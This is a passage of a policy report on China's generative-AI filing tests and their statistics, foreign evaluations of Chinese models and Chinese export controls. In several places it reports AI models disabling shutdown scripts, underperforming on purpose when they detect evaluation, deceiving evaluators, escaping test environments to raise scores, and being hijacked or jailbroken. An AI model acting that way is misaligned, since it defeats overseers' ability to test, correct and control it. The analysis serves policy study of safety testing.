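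The public sees almost none of this. Pi and colleagues, one of whom works at a Chinese university, could not easily observe how officials verify a submission or whether they have the capacity to do so. They compare China with Britain, where government departments publish long records of the algorithms they use but no regulator reviews them. One record, for a police tool that predicts domestic abuse, lists 46 risk factors and includes a commitment to an impact assessment before deployment. Anyone who read the record in 2025 could see that the assessment was still missing. A Chinese self-assessment could have an equally large omission, and only the company and the officials would know.

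An outsider can open an account with a filed chatbot and ask it questions, but this shows only how the released product behaves that day. If the chatbot gave instructions for a cyberattack, the tester could not tell whether officials had missed the danger, never tested for it, or examined an earlier version that refused.

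## What the Chinese tests measure, and whether they cover catastrophic risks

Companies preparing a filing follow a standard that lists 31 risks, most of them kinds of forbidden, unfair or inaccurate speech. The list has no entry for help with hacking or biological weapons, or for a model that escapes its operators' control. So if an approved chatbot gives someone working instructions for a cyberattack, the most likely reason is that no rule required anyone to test for it.

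TC260 first finalised the requirements in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document released that February. The national standard in force since November 2025 is based on it and keeps nearly all of its numbers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, provides both in English.

### The 31 risks

The list has five groups:

- Breaches of "socialist core values" (eight risks). These include incitement to subvert the state, harm to the national image, separatism, the promotion of terrorism or violence, and false and harmful information. A final item catches anything else the law prohibits.
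- Discrimination (nine), for example by ethnicity, belief, region or health.
- Commercial violations (five), such as infringing intellectual property or disclosing trade secrets.
- Violations of other people's rights (seven), among them defamation, invasion of privacy and danger to physical or mental health.
- Unsuitability for sensitive services (two). In medicine, finance or automatic control, a grossly inaccurate or useless answer counts as a risk of its own.

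Testers could fit questions about weapons under the existing entries, but no company has to include them. Instructions for making a nerve agent would arguably endanger someone's physical health, and they might also fall under the catch-all. The entry on terrorism concerns promoting it, which a laboratory protocol does not do.

The required number of questions for each risk shows the drafters' priorities. A company's question bank needs at least 50 questions for each risk in the first two groups and at least 20 for each of the others. That makes 1,130 compulsory questions, of which 850 (three quarters) concern political content and discrimination. The whole bank must have at least 2,000 questions, so a company could devote the other 870 to weapons and hacking.

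### How a company runs the tests

The Guangzhou company that trained its own model should have begun its tests before the training. For each source of data, such as a website or an open dataset, the company checks a random sample and rejects the source if more than 5 per cent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", which mainly means that it contains a risk from the first four groups. It repeats the check after collecting the data. The standard also requires the company to combine foreign and domestic data in "reasonable" proportions, but does not define "reasonable".

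The company then compiles a list of at least 10,000 keywords, which it updates weekly. The list must include at least 200 terms for each of the eight political risks and 100 for each kind of discrimination, but the other groups have no minimum. Keywords and classifiers (separate models trained to recognise risky text) help to clean the training data and check the model's answers.

The tests use three banks of questions. The main bank covers all 31 risks, and the company refreshes it monthly. Two smaller banks, of at least 500 questions each, test refusals. One contains questions the model should refuse, and the other contains questions it should answer, on subjects including China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age and health. Without the last bank, a company could get a perfect score by training its model to refuse every question about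 China.

| Check | 2024 document | National standard |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by hand | 4,000 items, 96% acceptable | 4,000 items of each type (text, images and so on), 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data, 98% acceptable | 10% of each type, 98% acceptable |
| Answers, checked by hand | 1,000 questions, 90% acceptable | Same |
| Answers, checked by software | 1,000 questions with keywords and 1,000 with classifiers, 90% acceptable in each | 1,000 questions by technical means, 90% acceptable |
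| Questions to refuse | 300 questions, at least 95% refused | Same |
| Questions to answer | 300 questions, at most 5% refused | Same |

All the sample sizes are minimums. An answer is acceptable if it contains none of the 31 risks. The test applies to the model's output before any outer filter alters it.

The national standard also requires more than its predecessor in some areas. The company must look for backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave), and its test questions must cover every language and medium the service supports. CSET's editors doubt that the stricter measures are enforceable, given how fiercely Chinese AI companies compete and how often they release new versions.

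A company that missed a pass mark in the 2024 document could report that it met the requirements "partially", describe what it had tried and set out a plan for improving. The document left officials to decide whether a partial pass was good enough. The minimum sizes of the question banks were only recommendations and did not affect the overall conclusion. The company could assess itself or hire an outside firm. A self-assessment needed the signatures of the people responsible for the company, for the safety assessment and for the assessment's legal part.

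Officials then put their own questions to the model. They have not published these questions, so the standard is evidence of what companies test but only indirect evidence of what the CAC tests.

### What a 90 per cent pass mark can detect

Suppose the company puts 1,000 questions to its model, and each answer independently has the same probability *p* of being acceptable. The model passes if at least 900 answers are acceptable. Its chance of passing is the binomial sum

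P(pass) = Σ C(1000, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(1000 − k), for k from 900 to 1,000,

where C(1000, k) is the number of ways of choosing k answers out of 1,000.

| True share of acceptable answers | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 88% | 2.7% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 92% | 99% |

This is a respectable test for ordinary content moderation. A model with a true rate of 88 per cent gives 880 acceptable answers out of 1,000 on average, with a standard deviation of √(1000 × 0.88 × 0.12), or about 10. It would have to score almost two standard deviations above its average to reach the 900 needed to pass. A model with a true rate of 92 per cent almost always passes.

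The standard requires more than one such check, which makes passing by luck harder. If the hand check and the software check used independent samples and judged answers equally well, a model that gives acceptable answers exactly 90 per cent of the time would pass both about 28 per cent of the time.

Repeated attempts make the tests easier to pass. The company runs these tests itself, and the 2024 document sets no limit on how often it may draw a new sample. With ten fresh samples, the 88 per cent model would have about a 24 per cent chance of passing at least once. Officials' own tests give some protection against a company that dishonestly resamples until it passes.

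If a question bank has only 2,000 questions, a sample of 1,000 uses half of it. The score then varies less from sample to sample than the table implies, but it depends more on which questions the company happened to write. The national standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve a model and then retesting it. If a company reused those questions in its assessment, the score would partly measure how well the model had learned them.

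### Why the pass mark cannot rule out a rare disaster

A pass mark of 90 per cent allows 100 bad answers in 1,000. All bad answers count equally, so a rude generalisation about people from Henan province lowers the score as much as instructions for making a bomb.

A model could even fail every question about one danger and still pass. If a bank of 2,000 questions contains 50 on terrorism, a random sample of 1,000 will include about 25 of them. A model that gave unacceptable answers to all 25 and acceptable answers to everything else would score 97.5 per cent. The refusal test has a higher pass mark, 95 per cent, but the same weakness. Its bank must contain at least 500 questions but needs only 20 on each risk. A sample of 300 from a 500-question bank would include about 12 of those 20, and a model can get 15 answers wrong and still pass.

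The drafters could fix this by allowing no failures for certain dangers, but the sample would still be too small to reliably catch rare failures. Suppose a model gives usable help with a biological weapon once in every 10,000 requests. If the company asks 20 such questions, it has a 99.8 per cent chance of seeing no failures. If it devotes all 1,000 questions to biological weapons, the chance is still 90 per cent. Yet a thousand people who each asked a hundred times would get usable help about ten times in total.

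If *n* trials produce no failures, a statistical rule of thumb puts the true failure rate below about 3/*n* with 95 per cent confidence. A thousand answers without a failure therefore put the rate below about three in 1,000. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, the company would need about 30,000 such answers, all on the dangerous subject.

The rule also depends on the test questions resembling the ones users will ask. Someone who wants a weapon will keep rewording the request, breaking it into harmless-looking parts and sharing whatever works. A pass rate on a fixed list of questions, however high, cannot limit how often that person succeeds. Testers of dangerous capabilities therefore have to try to break the model's safeguards, or test what the model can do without them.

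### Catastrophic risks in TC260's documents

TC260 has known about these dangers since at least 2024, when it told companies in its test document to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to its possible use in writing malware or creating biological or chemical weapons. But the warning is in chapter 4, and the safety assessment covers only chapters 5 to 8, so a company could pass every check without considering these dangers. The national standard's requirements no longer include the warning, and its list of risks still omits these dangers.

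The committee instead moved the subject to its AI Safety Governance Frameworks, which are guidance. TC260 issued the *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* on 9 September 2024 to put into practice the Global AI Governance Initiative, a Chinese diplomatic programme. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng says this version focuses on risks inherent in the technology and in its application.

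The September 2025 version went much further on catastrophic risks, according to Sheehan and Singer's *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025). Its drafters warned of losing control over knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. They thought extremists might acquire it through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers. They also discussed humans losing control of AI itself and proposed "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, considered the treatment of extreme risks one of the most important changes.

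Its main safeguard against weapons knowledge is to keep sensitive data out of training. The existing data checks could help a little. If one document in a million explained how to make a weapon, a hand-checked sample of 4,000 would have about a 0.4 per cent chance of including one. The software check covers a tenth of the data and would be much more likely to catch one if the right keywords had been added, but the standard requires keywords only for political content and discrimination.

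The 2025 framework acknowledged that open-weight models could make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models." Sheehan and Singer found its proposed remedy unsatisfying because it only called for stronger assessment of how flaws spread from one model to others. They preferred the framework's recommendation to establish a national system for assessing AI safety, since China would need good evaluation if it wanted to avoid heavier regulation.

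### What Framework 3.0 adds

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which appeared on 14 September, addresses concerns well beyond those covered by the filing tests. The CAC, which runs the filing system, guided the work, and its data and technology centre helped draft the framework, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

The preface raises the possibility that AI will improve itself faster than people can foresee or control. The general principles include commitments to study "consensus" rules for catastrophic AI risks and to keep AI under human control at all times. The drafters also want to use the World AI Cooperation Organization, the international body China initiated, as a forum for safety governance.

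Two passages bear directly on outside review. The drafters write that the developer of a closed model designs its safeguards alone, under rules that are not transparent, and that outsiders find these safeguards hard to audit and verify. Most advocates of foreign inspection would make much the same case against relying on a developer's word. The drafters also criticise open models, because users can remove or weaken the safeguards and nobody can repair every copy.

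The remark about closed models may be aimed at companies other than Chinese ones. The Straits Times noted in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) that Chinese developers have promoted open-weight models partly because security teams can inspect them and adapt them for defence. The leading American models are closed, but China has closed models too, and the wording makes no exception for them.

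The second passage concerns models that behave differently when tested. A model may take system permissions without authorisation, deceive its evaluators or hide its capabilities. The drafters cite industry reports of models that disabled the scripts meant to shut them down, and of others that deliberately performed worse once they detected an evaluation. In some cases a model broke out of its test environment and into real outside systems to improve its score. The drafters conclude that such behaviour challenges the validity of safety testing.

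In the filing tests, as in any others, a model could recognise from the bank of 2,000 questions that it is being tested, and behave well for that reason. To rule that out, officials need to compare the model's behaviour when it does and does not appear to suspect a test, or study its internal workings. Access to two test accounts, one with a filter and one without, is not enough for either.

The same framework covers cyberattacks at length. It predicts that AI will let people with little skill carry out complex attacks by giving orders in ordinary language. It also warns that, even without a malicious user, a model with a legitimate task might decide by itself that breaking into a system is the best way to finish it. It notes that advanced models have repeatedly completed multi-step simulated attacks.

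The framework includes technical countermeasures, guidelines for companies that develop models, and an appendix on managing AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Wen told China Central Television that the framework is not mandatory but that regulators can use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies. In the fuller text of the interview, reprinted in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the interviewer also pointed out that the framework sets "red lines" for downloading and using open-source models. A provincial official could therefore cite the framework when asking a company to test for hacking skills, and the company would be unwise to refuse, although no published rule requires the official to ask.

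### The standards announced in November 2026

No published filing test yet requires a company to measure whether its model can help with weapons, how skilled it is at cyberattacks, or whether people could lose control of it. Officials may test for some of these privately. Chen reported a state-led benchmark in July 2026, but the concerns he named were data leaks and hallucinations (confident false statements), so it may not cover these risks either.

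On 3 November 2026 the state planning commission announced broader plans for regulating AI, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of the commission's department for innovation and high technology, promised to speed up a basic AI law and to establish safety standards and ethical rules for the whole life cycle of AI. Separate legislation would cover data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI.

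The filing tests apply when a company offers a service to the public. Standards for the "whole life cycle" would presumably also cover training and internal testing, so they might reach the models that Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts. Requiring companies to test a model for dangerous capabilities before anyone uses it, even internally, would be a bigger change than any addition to the list of 31 risks.

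That is still a guess about a plan. Wang announced no list of risks or timetable, and standards often bind companies only when a regulation or an official requires them. TC260's record suggests how long the work could take. It published a preliminary version of the test document in October 2023 and the final version in February 2024. The national standard followed in April 2025 and took effect that November. If officials were in a hurry, they could issue another technical document within months.

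Some standards work moved quickly. In January 2025, four months after the first framework, TC260 released a draft plan of the standards needed to implement it. Sheehan and Singer report that some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force by October. Labelling suited a regulator that already policed online content, but standards for weapons tests would be harder to develop.

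In Eastmoney's *国家发改委：人工智能安全挑战需要各国共同面对* (2026), Wang also calls AI safety a challenge that no single company, industry or country can solve, and proposes joint research on safety standards, coordination between regulators, and shared warnings about vulnerabilities and risks. He does not mention letting anyone inspect a Chinese model. Joint standards would still help inspectors, who could compare results across countries only if those countries tested in the same way.

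China's recent international standards work resembles the existing test more than Framework 3.0. The State Administration for Market Regulation, one of the two bodies that issued the national test standard, has worked with several other countries on a guideline for generative AI risks. It describes the guideline as the world's first proposed international standard on governing generative AI. Its examples, reported in Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026), were deepfakes and model "poisoning", the corruption of a model through its data.

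### From censorship tests to weapons tests

Hogue-Spears's case for reusing the compliance system rests on the idea that a state that can hold back a chatbot for saying the wrong thing about its leaders could presumably hold one back for helping to make a virus. This requires both the legal power to block a model and the skill to judge it, and the claim about legal power is much stronger.

China could use almost all of its existing legal power to require tests for catastrophic risks. TC260 could add a 32nd risk to the list without any change in the law, and companies that need a filing number would have little room to object. Few governments could introduce a compulsory weapons test for public chatbots so easily. The main legal gap is the exemption for models that a company keeps for internal use.

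Much less of the testing skill would carry over. In a content test, a trained official can read a model's answer and recognise a forbidden opinion, and software can catch many that officials miss. But when a model describes how to culture a pathogen, only a specialist can judge whether the method would work, whether it omits a vital step and whether it gives a novice more than a textbook would. Keywords are a poor guide because the dangerous version of a protocol may use the same words as the harmless one.

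A refusal is also weaker evidence of safety when the risk is catastrophic. A censor only needs a chatbot to refuse to discuss a banned subject, but an examiner who sees it refuse to explain how to make a toxin still doesn't know whether it could. A proper test would measure the model's ability with its safeguards removed, which the filing standard never requires.

Tests for autonomous hacking or loss of control differ even more from a list of questions. The examiner has to give the model tools and a long task, watch what it does over many steps, and make sure it cannot reach real systems. TC260's own account of models that escaped from test environments shows why containing a model is difficult.

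A censorship test can also afford to miss more than a test for catastrophic risks, because censors have other defences. The 2024 document told companies to take measures such as suspending a user who entered illegal or unhealthy information three times in a row or five times in a day, and companies can delete a bad answer or retrain the model after a complaint. These measures come too late once a model has given a working weapon recipe to someone who would use it.

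Chinese institutions could acquire these skills, and they have a head start in hacking. TC260 is a cybersecurity committee. The national computer emergency response centre helped draft the test standard and jointly released the 2025 framework. Wang Ruomeng said a Chinese model had recently helped handle an international security incident. Biology looks harder, because the national standard lists about forty drafting organisations, including technology companies, universities, police researchers and telecoms operators, but no biological or medical institute. If Beijing adds catastrophic risks to the filing tests, it will probably start with cyberattacks.

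Sheehan and Singer judged in 2025 that methods for measuring AI safety were immature everywhere and that China lagged behind the United States in evaluating frontier risks. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-affiliated institute, acknowledged in its *人工智能安全治理蓝皮书* (2026) that safety testing was becoming harder and that traditional management methods fitted AI poorly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists both the assessment of loss-of-control risk and secure infrastructure for evaluations as research priorities. A foreign inspector would have better methods in some areas but would still lack finished tests for some dangers.

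This gap weakens the claim that foreigners don't need to examine a model the CAC has already approved, because the approval doesn't show whether the model poses weapons or loss-of-control risks. The gap also makes one kind of foreign test easier to accept politically. A foreign tester can test a model on pathogens without asking it about the Communist Party, and so without second-guessing the official who approved its political answers.

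Weapons tests have their own sensitivities, though, because a good set of questions about biological weapons reveals which steps the examiners consider difficult, and detailed results reveal what a country's best models can do. Security agencies on both sides would want a say in who saw the questions or the results. Chinese officials might find it easier to share the results of tests for discriminatory language, which the filing system already produces, but an inspector concerned with catastrophic risks would have little use for them.

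## Testing across borders without an agreement

American officials have published at least five evaluations of Chinese AI models since September 2025 without needing the Chinese government's permission. Chinese officials decide whether an American company may offer AI features on the phones it sells in mainland China. Neither practice depends on an agreement between the two governments.

### American tests of Chinese models

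The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. President Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan directed the center to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results. The center has since changed its name, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, but it published the evaluations described here under the old name.

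In the first evaluation, published on 30 September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

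DeepSeek did much worse on security. CAISI gave AI agents tasks in a simulated environment, along with malicious instructions meant to divert them. Agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, followed those instructions 12 times as often on average as agents running on leading American models. Some sent phishing emails or gave away login details. When testers used a common jailbreak, a trick for getting round a model's refusals, R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

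In December 2025 CAISI reported on Kimi K2 Thinking, a model made by Moonshot. Kimi solved 40 per cent of one set of hacking challenges, the same as DeepSeek V3.1, while GPT-5 solved 73.5 per cent. Kimi slightly beat GPT-5 on a set of competition maths problems. When testers asked it political questions, it agreed with about 26 per cent of the Communist Party's talking points in Chinese and 7 per cent in English. It showed very little censorship in Spanish or Arabic.

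*How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) found that Chinese models are less uniformly pro-China than the stereotype suggests. Ozerov's company, Vals AI, asked Chinese and other models hundreds of politically sensitive questions in several languages. GLM-5.3 Flash, from the Beijing company Z.ai, replied in English that China violates human rights and that the United Nations has extensively documented this. The Chinese filing tests cover every language a service supports, so the versions that companies file may behave differently from the ones foreigners test, or officials may care much less about answers in English.

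### Measuring how far behind a model is

CAISI (2026) estimated in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. The method comes from the statistics of school exams. Each AI model *i* has an ability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

CAISI fitted these values to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, then put ability on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. This 460-point gap multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93 per cent of the tasks on which V4 Pro has an even chance. The eight-month estimate comes from comparing V4 Pro with GPT-5, an older American model that performed about as well.

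DeepSeek reported that V4 Pro performed as well as American models released only two months earlier, but it had chosen which benchmarks to report. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw any results, and two of them had unpublished tasks. A model can do well on a public benchmark because its training data contained the questions, so the unpublished tasks probably give the better comparison.

A similar gap appears in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). The testers considered GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June. Its scores, in per cent, compare with those of three American models as follows:

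| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91 | 91 | 96 | 93 |
| Moving programs to another language (PortBench, unpublished) | 42 | 61 | 78 | 80 |
| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive) | 39 | 48 | 71 | 66 |
| Turning known flaws into attacks (ExploitBench) | 21 | 38 | 41 | 57 |

Z.ai had published no results of its own on hacking, safeguards or resistance to hijacking. The SemiAnalysis figures in China Economic Review showed that this is normal for Chinese developers.

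CAISI's findings on safety were mixed. None of the publicly known hijacking attacks worked against GLM-5.2, a great improvement on DeepSeek's results nine months earlier. The model also refused most of a set of 30 openly malicious hacking requests. But it never refused in ten tasks that involved building a working attack on a browser component and stated no bad intent. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models, and in more detail. CAISI did not check whether those answers were correct, so the result is weak evidence about how much they would help someone make a weapon.

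### Tests by Britain and Japan

Britain's AI Security Institute joined CAISI in July 2026 to test Moonshot's Kimi K3. They had the model attack a simulated corporate network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no defenders, so a real one would be harder to attack, but the testers concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself once someone had given it a way in.

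The British institute, AISI, has also published an analysis of open-weight models. It found that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

On 30 October 2026, Japan's AI Safety Institute published a test of GLM-5.3, the next model in the series. The model's ability to write attack code was more than twice its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

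### Why the testers needed no consent

CAISI downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2 from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers. To check its setup, it reproduced two of the scores Z.ai had published. It sent no queries to Z.ai's API, so the company could not refuse the test and may not have known about it.

Running the weights also helps testers tell whether a behaviour comes from the model or from software around it. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, noted that CAISI had run DeepSeek's models locally, so the censorship it found appears to be part of the models. A tester who used only DeepSeek's website could not have ruled out a separate filter. Chinese officials use their two test accounts to make the same distinction.

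The Kimi K3 test shows how much harder testing is without the weights. Moonshot released the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, but the assessment appeared on 23 July. Because of the way the model was hosted, the testers ran only some of their hacking tests. Their estimate of its overall hacking ability is based on a single benchmark of 41 tasks, so it is much less certain than their estimates for other models.

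CAISI tested no Chinese model with its refusals trained away, although having the weights made this possible, so it treats its results on safeguards as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the models.

### What these tests cannot show

The tests provide little evidence about the safeguards Chinese companies put around their own products. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 without an outer filter, as a business installing it would by default, but ran the American closed models with their usual filters on. This comparison is fair for a business choosing between them, though someone using Z.ai's own chatbot might get quite different answers.

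Weights do not come with a record of the training data either. In July 2026 the White House official Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, meaning training on that model's outputs (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Researchers replied that the evidence was lacking (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). Moonshot's training records might settle such a dispute where benchmark scores could not, but foreign officials would need the company's cooperation to see them.

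Testing can also miss hidden backdoors. NIST says its evaluators should look for them in foreign systems, but a model with a backdoor could score normally on every benchmark until someone used its secret trigger.

The largest gap is that foreign testers cannot examine a model before its developer releases it. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but delayed publishing the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. The company considered the model unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). If the company had kept GLM-5.3 for internal use, neither foreign governments nor the CAC would have had anything to test.

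### The American security case

The test results support the American case most directly for government use of AI agents. An agent that reads an agency's email must ignore instructions planted by an attacker, and DeepSeek's models did badly at this. According to NIST, CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, to help evaluate AI during procurement. In 2026 the government removed DeepSeek from civilian agencies.

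The restrictions began before the tests, however. The US Navy and NASA told their staff not to use DeepSeek in January 2025, eight months before CAISI published its evaluation, and Italy, Taiwan and Australia imposed restrictions at about the same time. A common worry was that the app sent users' data to China, where the authorities might demand it. CAISI ran the models on its own servers, so its evaluation did not test for this, but it gave the US government another reason for a policy that several agencies had already adopted.

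American officials also worry about what hackers could do with Chinese models, and removing DeepSeek from government computers does not reduce that risk. *Red Lines*, a 2026 report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that the United States cannot control the use of an open-weight model through the model itself. It recommends that the Commerce Department publish a security assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release. Defenders could learn from it which attacks to expect, even though nobody could recall the weights.

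### The Chinese charge of protectionism

Li (2026) writes in *Kimi K3 under fire, part 2* that Chinese officials, state-backed media and policy commentators presented the scrutiny of Kimi K3 as part of a wider American effort to contain China's rise in open-weight AI. Beijing had complained similarly about the early restrictions on DeepSeek. In February 2025 Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, accused governments of stretching the idea of national security and turning trade and technology into political issues.

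The Chinese magazine *Beijing Cultural Review* gave a fuller version of the argument in September 2026, when it published a translation of *Red Lines*. Its editors wrote that the report did not represent objective facts and that its "security threats" ultimately served to lobby for suppressing China. In their view, cheap Chinese models weaken the United States' hold on software, payments and satellite navigation, which it can use as a weapon, as it did when it restricted Russia's access to some American software.

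Some evidence supports this charge. CAISI measures the price and popularity of Chinese models as well as their safety, though neither price nor popularity is a security flaw. When the DeepSeek evaluation came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and promised continued American leadership. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) reported that Washington's debate about banning Chinese open models came as those models were gaining users abroad. A ban on DeepSeek's products covers even a copy that runs safely on American servers, but it doesn't cover an American model with the same weaknesses.

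But CAISI has also published results that help Chinese developers. In 2025 it found that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than a comparable American one, but by May 2026 it was reporting that V4 Pro cost less than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. It also praised GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking, which it would be unlikely to do if its aim were propaganda. The British and Japanese tests make it harder to dismiss concern about Chinese models' hacking abilities as American marketing.

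The measurements seem trustworthy, but the restrictions go further than the measurements justify, partly because of security concerns that no benchmark can measure and probably for commercial reasons too. Because Article 19 requires companies to assist inspectors, a foreign government might reasonably worry about what else Chinese officials could demand of a company, or about the company's next update.

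The Chinese objections that Li and the *Beijing Cultural Review* describe are about American motives, not about whether only the CAC may test Chinese models. An exclusive right to test would be hard to defend once a developer has let anyone download its weights. Developers with customers abroad also can't easily ignore criticism from foreign testers. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights four weeks after CAISI criticised the safeguards of GLM-5.2, though the timing does not prove a connection.

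### Foreign services under Chinese rules

China controls foreign AI services by restricting access to them. The Interim Measures apply to any generative service offered to the mainland public, wherever the provider is based. Under Article 20, if a service from abroad breaks Chinese rules, the CAC tells the responsible agencies to take "technical measures" against it, which in practice means blocking it. The article doesn't require anyone to test the model first.

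Article 23 requires foreign investment in generative AI to comply with China's investment laws, which restrict foreign ownership of many online services. A foreign company that wants to file its own model therefore has to solve a licensing problem as well as pass the tests. It is much easier to register an application that uses a model a Chinese company has already filed. Samsung, for example, used Baidu's ERNIE for some AI features on the Galaxy phones it launched in China in 2024.

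Under TC260's 2024 test document, companies building a service on someone else's foundation model were supposed to use one already filed with the authorities. Read literally, this ruled out a public chatbot built on a foreign open-weight model such as Meta's Llama unless somebody had first filed the model itself.

American companies have also kept their models out of China. OpenAI began blocking API access from the mainland in July 2024. As a result, the CAC has had few occasions to review a leading American model, and the lists of approved services are weak evidence of how strictly it would treat one.

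### Apple's application

Apple is the most important foreign company to have tried to offer generative AI in mainland China. In October 2024 it launched Apple Intelligence in the United States, a set of features that rewrite text, summarise messages and edit pictures. They use models on the phone and on Apple's servers, and can pass harder questions to ChatGPT. Apple needed official approval to offer anything similar in mainland China. Its sales that year in Greater China, which also includes Hong Kong and Taiwan, were about $67 billion.

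In November 2024 a senior CAC official told the Financial Times that foreign companies would face a long and difficult process if they brought their own models, but that using a Chinese model officials had already vetted would be fairly simple. These two routes correspond closely to generative AI filing and application registration, respectively.

Apple chose to work with a Chinese partner, Alibaba. In February 2025 Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, confirmed that iPhones sold in China would use its AI, and The Information reported that the two companies had submitted their features to the CAC. Bloomberg described a plan in which Apple's own models would still run on the phone, and a layer of Alibaba's software would filter content as the government required. Under that plan, Apple could not have relied entirely on Alibaba's earlier filings, because officials had not yet vetted Apple's models.

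The New York Times reported in May 2025 that White House and congressional officials had questioned Apple about the deal, fearing that it would help a Chinese company improve its AI and would spread Chinese censorship. The following month the Financial Times reported that the application was stuck at the CAC, and the newspaper's sources blamed the US-China trade war.

In June 2025, outsiders could not tell whether the CAC had found anything wrong with the product. The agency might have objected to some of the product's answers, or it might have been withholding approval as a bargaining chip. American companies can therefore make much the same complaint about Chinese review that Chinese commentators make about American restrictions. They face the added difficulty that the CAC, unlike CAISI, does not publish its results.

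### Review as the price of entry

Apple was willing to submit its product to Chinese officials because it wanted to sell phones. Chinese developers might likewise accept foreign tests if a large enough market required them. Governments have been much less willing to accept foreign review. NIST also tasks the office that evaluates Chinese models with guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". Beijing insists on reviewing foreign services for its own public and objects when Washington uses security findings to restrict Chinese ones. Each government claims the right to judge what enters its market, but neither has agreed to let the other review its developers.

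This leaves foreign testers dependent on the commercial decisions of Chinese companies. CAISI could examine GLM-5.2 thoroughly because Z.ai had published the weights. If Z.ai kept its next model closed, or if Beijing restricted the export of weights, CAISI would have to test the model through an API, and the company could close CAISI's account at any time.

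## Chinese legal limits on giving foreigners access to models

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed restricting the export of the country's most advanced models. Their Announcement No. 48 (商务部, 2026) would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to a catalogue of technologies that companies may export only with a licence or not at all. It also imposed a registration duty that took effect that day and lasts until the ministries adopt a final list.

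China's catalogue of banned and restricted technology exports dates from 2001. In 2020 the ministries used it to restrict exports of personalised recommendation technology, which gave Beijing a say in any sale of TikTok's algorithm. Under the December 2023 edition, they can ban or restrict an export on grounds that include national security, public morals and human health.

### Which models the draft list covers

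Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) goes through the annex to the announcement item by item. A company would need a licence to export the core technology of a large model that meets any one of these conditions:

- its training took at least 10^26 operations (single arithmetic steps);
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters (individual weights);
- it ranks in the global top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

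The parameter threshold is much easier to reach than the one for computing. A common rule of thumb multiplies the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words) by six times the number of parameters the model uses for each token. Many large models use only a small part of their parameters at a time. A model with 2 trillion parameters that used 50 billion of them per token, and learned from 30 trillion tokens, would need about

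6 × (5 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 operations.

That is 9 per cent of the computing threshold, but the company would need a licence anyway because of the model's size.

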